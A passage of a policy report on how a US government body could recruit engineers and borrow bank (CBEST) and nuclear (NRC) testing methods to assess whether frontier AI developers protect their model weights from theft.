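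The normal salary ceiling is the vice president's official pay, which is $292,300 for 2026 (White House, 2025). The ceiling may be lower in practice, because Congress had frozen the vice president's actual pay until at least the end of January. The secretary can pay exceptional people up to 150 percent of a cabinet secretary's official pay, or $379,650. The secretary or a delegate must approve each of them by name, and their appointments are renewable, not permanent.

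These rules are generous by government standards, but hiring under them started very slowly. The department hoped to make 150 job offers by the end of September 2022. By August it had hired about four people, according to internal documents described in Nextgov's *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent is slow* (2022). It finished the fiscal year with 21 hires. Nextgov's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023) put the total at about 80 in April 2023, 17 months after the system began.

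Later results from the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity hiring program were better. ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program* reports 345 offers, 189 hires (about half in entry-level jobs) and two-year retention of 94 percent. The department's chief information officer admitted that the launch had taken too long. According to FedAgent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*, the inspector general later found that the program had produced only several hundred of an estimated 2,000 hires. The inspector general linked the department's wider trouble hiring technical staff to private-sector pay, complicated clearance requirements and inconsistent practices across its agencies.

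The department had recently hired much faster without the new system. In a 2021 recruiting drive, it hired almost 300 cybersecurity workers within a few months and made another 500 tentative offers, according to ITPro's *DHS beats expectations with cyber security hiring spree*. Starting a new personnel system evidently caused some of the early delay, so low pay can't explain all of it.

The talent system failed as a way to hire thousands of people, but a team of assessors would need only dozens. The system had hired 189 people, almost four times the 50 the plan requires, and most of them stayed. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove the system could attract the 16 engineers, because someone who runs clusters for OpenAI has very different job options from a graduate taking a first job in network security.

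The system is also available only to the Department of Homeland Security, so CISA could use it, but CAISI and the NSA would need other authority.

### Retention money spread too widely

CISA also spent more than $138 million between fiscal years 2020 and 2024 on payments to retain cybersecurity staff, but the inspector general found that the agency had not targeted the money well at the people it most needed, ExecutiveGov reported. FedScoop's *DHS watchdog finds mismanagement in critical cyber talent program* reported that some of the money went to employees without critical cybersecurity backgrounds.

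Each recipient got about $21,000 to $25,000 a year, and CISA paid 348 people back pay they were not entitled to, according to ExecutiveGov. CISA accepted all eight of the inspector general's recommendations, which included tightening eligibility rules and recovering improper payments.

The program cost nearly $28 million a year on average, spread across much of CISA's workforce. That money could have paid for a 50-person assessment team, which would cost $20 million a year at $400,000 per person, including equipment and offices.

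### Federal pay and the market

The next table compares the main federal pay limits with what the assessors might earn elsewhere. The federal limits are for 2026. The talent system's typical salaries are for 2025, as are the approximate figures for Britain and the developers.

| Job or pay system | Annual pay | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| General Schedule | Up to $197,200 | Includes local supplements |
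| Senior technical and scientific posts | Up to $228,000 | Few posts, for specialists above the normal grades |
| Talent system, top technical level | $168,900 to $212,500 | Typical starting range, 15 or more years' experience |
| Talent system, highest possible salary | $379,650 | Named approval by the secretary or a delegate |
| Britain's AI Security Institute, technical staff | £65,000 to £145,000 | Includes an allowance for technical skills |
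| Security and infrastructure engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic | $300,000 to $400,000, sometimes more | Advertised base salary, before shares |

The General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, is poorly suited to San Francisco, where several of the AI developers are. Federal employees there receive a 46.34 percent supplement, but the law caps their total salary at $197,200, as shown in the US nuclear regulator's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*. An engineer in the top grade reaches the cap at the third of ten steps, so later step increases don't raise their pay.

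Senior technical and scientific posts can pay about $31,000 more, according to the federal Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST*. CAISI might be able to use such posts for a few leading engineers, but the top salary is still well below the usual range at a developer.

The talent system comes closer to matching developers' pay. The DHS Cybersecurity Service's *Career Level Guide* (2025) lists a 10 percent supplement for staff in the Washington area, which would raise the top of the typical technical range to about $234,000. The guide also allows higher salaries for widely recognized experts in limited circumstances. The highest possible salary could match many developers' base pay.

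Paying all 16 engineers the maximum would cost about $2.7 million a year more than paying them $212,500 each, which is very little compared with the value of the models. It may be harder to persuade a homeland security secretary to approve 16 salaries higher than the secretary's own.

The government cannot match the stock that AI developers give their employees. An engineer who joined a developer early may hold stock worth many years' salary, and new hires may hope for the same. Even doubling the federal salary might not be enough to attract them. The most plausible recruits are engineers who have already made their money or who care more about the work than the pay.

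In December 2025, the Trump administration announced US Tech Force, a program to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. Most would be early in their careers, and salaries would be roughly $150,000 to $200,000. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other companies signed up as partners.

The program could supply useful assistants, but even if it fills every place, it is poorly designed for assessing defenses. A person who spends eight months waiting for a clearance and another six learning the job has ten months left of a two-year term, barely enough for one full test. Early-career technologists also usually haven't run a large training cluster. And a recruit who hopes to work for one of the partner companies afterward has a reason not to give that company a failing assessment. Longer terms for experienced engineers would work better.

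### Waiting for clearances

A good recruit may take another job before the government finishes checking them. A July 2026 DHS posting for its top cybersecurity jobs required eligibility for a Top Secret clearance with access to especially sensitive intelligence. The tests and interview take about four hours, no worse than applying to a technology company. But the background investigation starts only after a tentative offer, and the final offer comes after the investigation. In early 2025, a Top Secret clearance typically took around eight months.

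AI may shorten background investigations. An official at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles most of them for the federal government, said that advanced AI can cut parts of the process from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Computers can search records quickly, but investigators still have to find former colleagues and arrange interviews. Three months later, 250 recruits were waiting at CISA, which suggests that the delay remained a serious problem.

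Agencies don't always have to wait for the full background investigation before a recruit starts work. According to GAO's *DHS Hiring*, the department uses an initial vetting process to decide whether a recruit can start early. An infrastructure engineer could do a lot of useful work while waiting, because a developer's network diagrams and code are commercial secrets and usually not classified. The engineer could build a practice cluster, learn the test methods and study companies' public security reports. This would save months of training time, but it might not allow an earlier inspection, because the developer might reasonably refuse to show its defenses to anyone who had not passed the full check.

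Citizenship is a harder limit, because American clearances are generally for US citizens and many engineers at American AI companies are citizens of other countries. A team could give uncleared engineers some of the work and have cleared colleagues handle the intelligence, but it would lose much of the benefit of combining that intelligence with the engineers' expertise.

Agencies could also recruit people who already hold clearances. Amazon and Microsoft run classified cloud services for the government, and some of their engineers have a clearance and experience with very large computer systems. However, Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so these engineers would probably have to sell their Amazon or Microsoft shares and recuse themselves from some assessments.

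### The move from intelligence agencies to AI companies

Agencies struggle to recruit engineers, and AI developers are also hiring from the agencies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarized a Financial Times report that OpenAI had hired from the CIA. Anthropic had hired from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching for threats among its own staff. Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025, had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

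The companies clearly need such people. Anthropic warned in a filing before its November stock market listing that people had applied for jobs there under false identities, and that foreign states might pressure employees. An experienced counterintelligence officer should be better than an ordinary recruiter at recognizing both.

Not everyone who moves from government to an AI company works on security. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) linked the rush for former intelligence staff to the companies' interest in government contracts. OpenAI says it hired Dan Driscoll, the former Army secretary, in November 2026 to advise on national security modernization and work with allies. A well-connected former official may help a company sell to the Pentagon without knowing anything about model checkpoints or outbound network traffic. Anthropic's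 national security advisory council includes a former senator and a former deputy director of the CIA, who are also unlikely to do hands-on security work such as looking for forgotten backups.

Developers could easily hire away the people the government needs. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for ten specialists in state attackers, so five developers that each followed it would need 50, while the 50-person assessment team would need eight. The companies can pay more, and they need these specialists more urgently because they have to defend themselves every day.

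But people who move from government to AI companies also gain a combination of skills that hardly existed a few years ago. An intelligence officer who spends three years at Anthropic can learn where a training cluster stores its files, who can change the serving code and which alarms the staff ignore. If that officer later joins a government team, they will be more useful to the government than when they left. Those who stay at the company also make an assessment easier if their clearances are still active, because they can discuss secret warnings with the assessors.

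The reports describe people leaving government, but none describes them coming back to assess security, so on present evidence the loss of staff is more certain than their return. The number of hires is unknown, and a few dozen departures would matter much more to a small specialist unit than to the intelligence agencies as a whole.

The government could do more to bring people back. Federal employees generally can't work on matters that affect their own investments, so a returning engineer would have to sell any shares in a developer. The government can let the engineer defer the tax on the sale. Anthropic's listing should make its shares easier to sell once any restrictions on early sales expire. After selling, a former Anthropic engineer could assess OpenAI or Google, although those companies might object to showing their defenses to someone who recently worked for a competitor.

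Moving from government to an AI company creates a different conflict. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, reported that Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, saw possible conflicts of interest in the Driscoll appointment. An assessor could favor a future employer more directly, by overlooking a weakness that nobody else may find. A one- or two-year ban on joining an assessed company would reduce the temptation. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so the ban would also close off most of the best jobs in the field and make recruiting harder.

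### Institutes that managed to hire

Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire AI experts. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, including some from leading developers. Its top advertised salary was about £145,000 (a little under $200,000), well below what a leading developer would pay and close to the General Schedule's cap.

The institute partly made up for its lower pay by letting researchers test unreleased models, publish much of their work and advise ministers on a new subject. Salaries are also generally lower in London than in San Francisco, so people already living in Britain gave up less by joining.

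Assessing defenses would be less attractive than other security jobs in some ways, because the work would be mostly secret, successes would be hard to demonstrate, and the companies might resent the findings. But few other jobs would let an engineer examine how every leading developer runs its clusters and then try to break in. Some good security people would find that more interesting than maintaining one company's defenses.

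The American experience is less encouraging. The government managed to recruit Collin Burns, who had rare experience, as director of CAISI, then pushed him out after four days because of that experience. Other people leaving AI developers for government jobs may now wonder whether the same could happen to them.

There is good evidence that a government institute can hire dozens of machine-learning specialists without matching what AI developers pay, but much less evidence that it could hire the infrastructure engineers needed to assess defenses.

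### Whether AI tools reduce the need

AI tools could help a small team do more. They can read large amounts of code, compare thousands of access permissions and search for forgotten copies of the weights. The three Hacktron researchers used a commercial AI model to break into OpenAI, and Anthropic's automated system tested the company's filters far faster than people had.

SILENTSHIELD allows a rough estimate of the effect. Its red team spent five months inside the network and three months with the defenders. If AI tools cut the first phase to one month and left the second unchanged, a test would take four months instead of eight. Testing five developers a year would then take 20 team-months instead of 40, and the team would shrink from 50 people to 25.

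That estimate may be optimistic, because a long test is partly meant to show whether the defenders eventually notice an intruder. A patient spy may do very little for weeks, and a faster search would not show whether the company could detect that. Attackers have the same tools, so assessors might need to return more often. Testing each developer twice a year would bring the team back to 50.

The tools are also most useful for checking the serving code, stored copies and network connections, where the team most needs its infrastructure engineers. They can't open a server to look for a replaced cable or judge whether a nervous employee is hiding something. With good tools, ten engineers might do the work of 16, but they would have to be skilled enough to recognize when the tools had missed something. A team with no infrastructure engineers could get a long, convincing report from an AI model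 and have no way to tell whether it had overlooked an important connection.

The best AI tools come from the companies under assessment. If a team used Claude through Anthropic's ordinary service to examine Anthropic's defenses, the company might be able to see what the team was looking for. If the team used a competitor's model instead, details of Anthropic's defenses could pass through the competitor's servers. Running a model on the government's own machines would keep both companies from seeing the team's work, but the team would then have a set of valuable weights to protect.

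## Bank and nuclear inspections as models for an AI assessor

An agency that can't hire enough specialists can have private firms do the testing and then judge the results itself. British financial regulators have worked this way for more than a decade. The American nuclear regulator does more of the work itself. It defines a type of attacker, then stages mock assaults to see whether a site's guards can stop such an attacker.

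### How the Bank of England tests banks

CBEST is a program of simulated cyberattacks on banks, insurers and other important financial companies in Britain. It has run since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. Regulators usually choose which company to test, but a company can also ask for a test, and a serious incident can prompt one.

The regulators begin by listing the services whose failure could harm customers or the financial system. The bank proposes a list of the computer systems that support those services, and the bank and regulators agree on what the testers should try to do to them, such as copy data, alter it or shut a system down. Only a small control group of senior staff knows about the test, so the bank's defenders respond as they would to a real attack.

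The bank then hires two private companies, one to gather intelligence and one to attack. Under the *CBEST Implementation Guide*, both must be accredited by the Bank of England and employ people who have passed specialist exams. The intelligence company works out who might plausibly attack the bank and what an outsider could learn about it. It then writes scenarios modeled on real attacks, and must always consider dishonest insiders and compromised suppliers. The regulators comment on the scenarios at a three-hour workshop before the attack begins.

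The testers attack live systems unless there is a legal or ethical reason not to, and usually report their progress every week. If they get stuck and the regulators agree, the bank can give them a "leg up" to the next stage so that the test also covers the inner defenses. Afterward, the testers say what they think they could have done with more time and money. They also score how well the bank detected and responded to the attack, and the bank can't vet that assessment before the regulators receive it.

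The guide suggests about six weeks for preparation, ten for intelligence, 14 for the attack and four for closing the test, but the average project takes nine to 12 months. The test has no pass mark. The bank writes a repair plan, which the regulators review and then monitor for another six to 12 months or longer. The whole process can therefore last two years, and an AI developer might train a new model and open several new sites in that time. However, the bank can fix a serious weakness as soon as the intelligence company finds it, and the testers can continue as if it were still there.

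### What the regulators see and what the tests find

The regulators' teams combine ordinary supervisors with cyber specialists, who help set the scope, question the scenarios and judge the repairs. The regulators don't carry out the attacks themselves.

How much the regulators can judge depends partly on what the reports contain. Under CBEST, a bank must remove technical details, including system names and configurations, before sharing its reports with them. This protects the bank if someone steals a report, but the same rule at an AI developer could lead to a report that mentions an outbound limit without giving the figure. CBEST contracts let the regulators demand drafts and supporting information. An AI version could go further and require a few essential numbers, such as the outbound limit, the size of the model and the number of copies.

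The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments, in which testers successfully used 469 tactics, an average of 36 per assessment. They found unpatched systems, weak passwords, passwords stored in spreadsheets, and help desks that did little to verify callers. Some companies had trouble detecting data leaving their networks, which would be a serious weakness for an AI developer.

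CISA's red team found much the same failures at a federal agency. Regulated financial companies have strong reasons to protect themselves, and regulators have tested them for years, so an AI developer should expect a good tester to find similar problems. The companies also rated their own use of threat intelligence above target in every category. Those ratings cover how well they learn about attackers rather than how well they keep them out, but they are still a reason to be wary of developers' self-assessments.

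The results are weaker evidence about defenses against top-tier state attackers. Highly capable state actors were among the attackers testers imitated most often, but testers who can get in through a weak password don't need a state's best methods. The Bank of England acknowledges that real attackers may have months to prepare and may ignore legal limits that testers must respect. The simulated attackers also wanted to disrupt the companies or make money, whereas a spy would try to copy model weights without disrupting anything.

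### Mock assaults on nuclear sites

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires nuclear power plants to be able to stop a "design-basis threat", an attacker with defined characteristics, equipment and tactics, from causing a release of radiation. Two fuel facilities, in Virginia and Tennessee, must also prevent the theft of nuclear material, including highly enriched uranium, which makes them the closest nuclear parallel to an AI developer.

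The NRC tests each site every three years with a force-on-force inspection. Inspectors walk around the site and rehearse attacks on a mock-up of it. They then write attack scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. A mock adversary force carries out the attack with simulated weapons and explosives, while a separate shift of guards continues to protect the site. At a power plant, the attackers try to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool.

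In 2025 the NRC held 33 exercises in 18 inspections, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. It rated 30 effective, two ineffective and one marginal. A marginal rating means that the attackers destroyed some but not all of the equipment they needed to destroy. Bad weather and a lapse in government funding canceled three more exercises. The NRC has recorded no more than two ineffective exercises in any year since 2018.

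These results could mean that the guards are good or that the mock attackers are too weak. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the NRC keeps the details secret. Two exercises every three years are also a small sample. A site whose guards lose to one attack in five would still win both exercises 64 percent of the time.

The NRC's grading would be poorly suited to model weights. The NRC has classed every ineffective exercise since 2018 as a finding of "very low" security significance, perhaps partly because sites quickly add temporary protection after a failure. But an AI developer can't undo the theft of a complete copy of its weights. A marginal result would also be hard to interpret, because a red team that got only a tenth of the file out might still have enough to build a dangerous model.

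The mock assaults test guards and physical barriers. The NRC checks computer security in separate inspections, which produced 41 of its 61 security findings at power plants in 2025. It has decades of practice in inspecting physical security but began the cyber inspections only in 2022, and it expects the number of cyber findings to fall as plants gain experience.

The NRC has its own inspectors, help from soldiers, and the power to fine a company or shut down a plant, which no proposed AI assessor has yet. But after the inspection cycle that ends in 2028, it plans to stop running the exercises and instead watch a single one that the plant runs itself. The change follows a 2024 law and a 2025 executive order that told the agency to streamline its work.

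An AI inspectorate might face the same pressure after a few years without a known theft. That record would be less reassuring than a nuclear plant's record of no attacks, because a company might never discover that someone had copied its weights.

### The exemption for foreign enemies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (10 CFR 50.13) says that applicants for a reactor license don't have to include measures specifically to protect against attacks or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. The rule dates from 1967, and a 2026 version of the commission's newer Part 53 licensing rules contains the same exemption under the title *Attacks and destructive acts*. The exemption matters here because people who want strict AI rules often cite nuclear plants as a model.

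A nuclear plant must be able to stop the attacker the NRC has defined, but it doesn't have to prepare for a foreign army. Requiring an AI company to stop a foreign state's highest-priority operation would therefore be a tougher standard than the United States sets for companies that run reactors, and AI developers could reasonably ask why they should have to meet it.

A foreign attack on a nuclear plant would probably be an act of war, which the armed forces exist to deter. Foreign intelligence services constantly steal secrets without starting wars, so an AI developer can't rely on the military in the same way. The NRC's exemption also concerns attacks and destructive acts, and copying a file destroys nothing. At the two fuel facilities, where theft is a serious danger, the NRC does require protection against it, but only against the attacker it has defined.

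The exemption suggests that the company could defend against a stated attacker while the government takes responsibility for anything stronger. AI developers might be responsible for reaching RAND's fourth security level but not its fifth, which RAND expected to require the government's help anyway. That would still be stricter than the nuclear standard, since the fourth level covers standard operations by leading state services. In return, the government would owe developers help against stronger attackers, such as secret warnings about suppliers or better vetting of staff.

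This would also make the assessor's job somewhat easier. Judging whether a company could stop 100 people with a year and $10 million is hard, but less so than judging whether it could stop any foreign state.

### A test for model weights

The American and British systems could work well together. The government would define a standard thief, as the NRC defines an attacker for nuclear plants, and testers would imitate that thief's attacks on the developer's live systems, as CBEST testers do with banks.

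At the hypothetical developer from the sample assessment, the thief might start with an ordinary engineer's account, a bribed administrator at the rented site, and one secret flaw in the serving software. The control group could give the testers the access that such a flaw would provide, so they wouldn't need to find a real one. The testers would then try to send out a 1-terabyte dummy file.

At the developer's limit of 1 megabit a second, sending out the whole file would take 93 days, so the testers could finish within a 14-week attack phase if they started in the first five days. At the lower rate that RAND suggests for the fourth level, they could send only about 13 gigabytes in 14 weeks, or a little over 1 percent of the file. They could measure the speed in an afternoon and calculate how much they could send, but only a longer test would show whether the security team notices a slow,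 steady leak.

CBEST also allows a bank's control group to include an outside supplier, so the cloud provider that owns the rented site could join the developer's group. The control group can pause a test that threatens to disrupt an important service. A developer would want the same power, because an accident on its training cluster could interrupt an expensive training run.

### Proposals for a new assessor

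Outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' safety and security claims are accurate, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Several recent proposals would create an assessor to do this, but some would have it examine the models and not the defenses around them.

Mingyan Liu of the Federation of American Scientists proposed in October 2026 that the Defense Department use federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. These are nonprofit bodies that work for the government under long contracts. Liu's candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a center run by MITRE. They already have secure facilities, technical staff and experience with the relevant agencies. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money.

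Liu's proposal is for the capability evaluations under Executive Order 14409 and would need several changes to cover defenses. The centers would have to inspect networks and buildings, which requires either the company's permission or a new law. They would need engineers who have run training clusters and people who know how states attack. The government would also have to tell the centers which attacker to test against. The Defense Department would be an awkward sponsor while it is in a legal fight with Anthropic, so a civilian agency might get better access.

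Under Liu's plan, cleared federal officials would make the final decision, so the contractor would not judge its own work. The officials would still have to understand the contractor's report.

Mitch and colleagues at RAND set out four arrangements. The strictest is a legal mandate run by a new institute in the Commerce Department. Developers would register their models and submit security plans to the institute, which would inspect the developers and could suspend their operations.

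In the second arrangement, developers would have to meet security standards before federal agencies could use their models. Outside assessors would audit the developers, and an extension of FedRAMP, the federal cloud program, would authorize them. Most leading developers want government business, so this could give the government a lot of influence. But a company might build a well-protected copy for federal customers and leave the same weights less protected on its training cluster. The authorization would be much more useful if it covered every copy.

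The third arrangement is an industry consortium that certifies its own members after an outside audit. Its members would know machine-learning infrastructure well, but as rivals they may not want to show each other their defenses. A consortium that relies on voluntary membership also has a reason to keep its standards easy to meet.

The fourth is voluntary help, including wider access to government penetration testing and vetting. This could improve vetting, one of the weakest areas in the sample assessment. IAPS's proposal for the NSA is similar but narrower, covering only the detection and analysis of threats. The NSA might catch an intruder without judging the company's defenses as a whole.

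In November 2026, Feldman and colleagues addressed their eight steps to the president. A president can act faster than Congress and can order agencies to provide experts, but has less power to send them into a private company's network. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to report how they protected their weights, though written reports provide much less evidence than an inspection. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the next president could also end an assessment program that relied on presidential orders.

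The most direct proposal is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy document from November 2026. It calls for teams of federal examiners who would work inside AI companies with full access to their facilities and models. They would check whether each model's safeguards match its risk and protect it from theft. Its examples include bank supervision, nuclear oversight, and the Defense Department staff who work inside weapons factories.

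The framework would give examiners access, presumably through a new law, but it doesn't specify which agency would employ them or where they would learn about computing clusters and foreign espionage. Its hazard scale would measure how dangerous a model is, so examiners would still need a definition of the attacker the company has to stop.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* describes resident examiners in more detail, through a story about an imaginary developer. Ten to 12 examiners work at the company permanently, much as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest banks, while separate specialists from a national laboratory test its models. Five developers would need 50 to 60 resident examiners, about as many people as it would take to test all five companies' defenses every year. But the story's five areas of risk don't include the theft of weights, so the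 examiners would have to take on that work too or hand it to another team.

In the story, the company reports every quarter how much of its research it has automated, and the examiners submit their own estimate for comparison. The same method would work well for the number of copies of the weights and the number of people who can read them. If the company reported four copies and the examiners estimated nine, either the company would have lost track or the examiners would have misunderstood the system, and both would want to know. Resident examiners could also notice a maintenance connection added a month after an annual inspection.

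The next table compares how the proposals would apply to defenses. The row on presidential action is a judgment about a president's usual powers.

| Proposal | Who supplies the expertise | Who grants access | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFRDC assessors | Nonprofit research centers | The developer, unless a law requires it | Federal agencies |
| Legal mandate | A new Commerce Department institute | Congress | The institute |
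| Authorization for federal use | Outside assessors | The developer, in return for federal business | The extended FedRAMP program |
| Industry certification | Outside auditors and member companies | The developer | An industry committee |
| Voluntary help | Government testers and vetting staff | The developer | Mostly the developer |
| Presidential action | Federal agencies | Usually the developer | Agencies that answer to the president |
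| Resident examiners | Federal examiners | Congress, presumably | The examiners and their agency |

The proposals are clearer about who would judge the results than about where the experts would come from. The FFRDC proposal is the most specific about the source of experts because it names existing organizations. Combining a legal mandate with FFRDC testers would work better than either alone. Congress would mandate access, the FFRDCs would supply testers who don't depend on developers' money, and a civilian agency would make the decision. The FFRDCs aren't bound by the main federal pay scale, but they would still have to recruit infrastructure engineers.

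Some developers might accept a version of such inspections. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers to secure their systems and on public institutions to support independent assessments. OpenAI could still object strongly to a particular assessor.

### Testers as targets

A firm that had tested all five frontier developers would know each one's weak points, and a foreign service might find the firm easier to attack than any of its clients.

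Assessors can reduce this danger. CBEST uses code names and strips technical details from reports, and the NRC keeps its detailed findings out of public reports. At an AI developer, testers could use a dummy file so they never handle the real weights. The regulator could read the full report at the company and take away only the conclusions and a few figures. The government should also vet the testers at least as carefully as the developer vets the people who can read its weights.

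Ten testers would be a small addition to the hypothetical developer's 600 employees, some of whom already know its defenses well. But few employees would know a tested route to the weights. The company should therefore fix the most serious vulnerabilities before the testers leave, so that what they remember soon becomes much less useful.

The Bank of England strongly encourages banks to change testers between assessments, because a new firm brings different methods. But if an AI developer hired a different ten-person team for each of three tests, 30 people would learn how to attack it. For model weights, it may be better to keep a small, well-vetted pool of testers and change who leads each test.

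### Testers who depend on their clients

In CBEST, the bank chooses and pays the companies that test it, so the testers have a reason to be lenient. But lenient testers could lose their Bank of England accreditation. Testers must also tell the regulators if they suspect that a bank has left weak systems out of the test, warned its defenders, or pressured the testers for a good result. If a bank uses the same testers again, the regulators ask it to explain why.

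These protections would be weaker in AI because there are so few clients. A firm that specialized in testing frontier developers might have only five potential customers, and it could lose a fifth of its market by offending one. A simple remedy would be for the regulator to choose the testers and bill the developer. The NRC already recovers most of its costs through fees on the companies it regulates, but those companies don't choose their inspectors.

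Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) would not be paid by the developers they assess, but they depend on the agency that sponsors them, which may have its own reasons to stay on good terms with a developer. Resident examiners who work beside the same engineers for years may become reluctant to embarrass them. Moving examiners to another developer every few years would help.

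### Regulators who can't judge their contractors

The last objection is that a regulator who doesn't understand training clusters can't tell a good test from a bad one. Accreditation shifts this problem to whoever decides which firms qualify. The existing CBEST exams cover intelligence work and simulated attacks. The guide doesn't mention machine-learning infrastructure, so an accredited firm could be excellent at simulating attacks on banks and still overlook a checkpoint on a training server.

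A regulator could check how well testing firms find flaws by hiding some on a practice cluster. Suppose it hides ten and accredits any firm that finds at least eight. A firm that misses 10 percent of flaws would qualify 93 percent of the time, but one that misses 70 percent would qualify about 0.2 percent of the time. This assumes that the flaws are equally hard to find and that missing one doesn't make a firm more likely to miss another. The hidden flaws would also have to resemble real ones, and the regulator would need new ones for each test because firms might share the answers.

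Nobody now has a measured estimate of how often an assessor misses a serious flaw, and the exercise would provide one. It would also need far fewer experts than inspecting every developer. Two or three good infrastructure engineers and an intelligence operator could probably design the flaws, and the same people could help the regulator question the contractors' reports.
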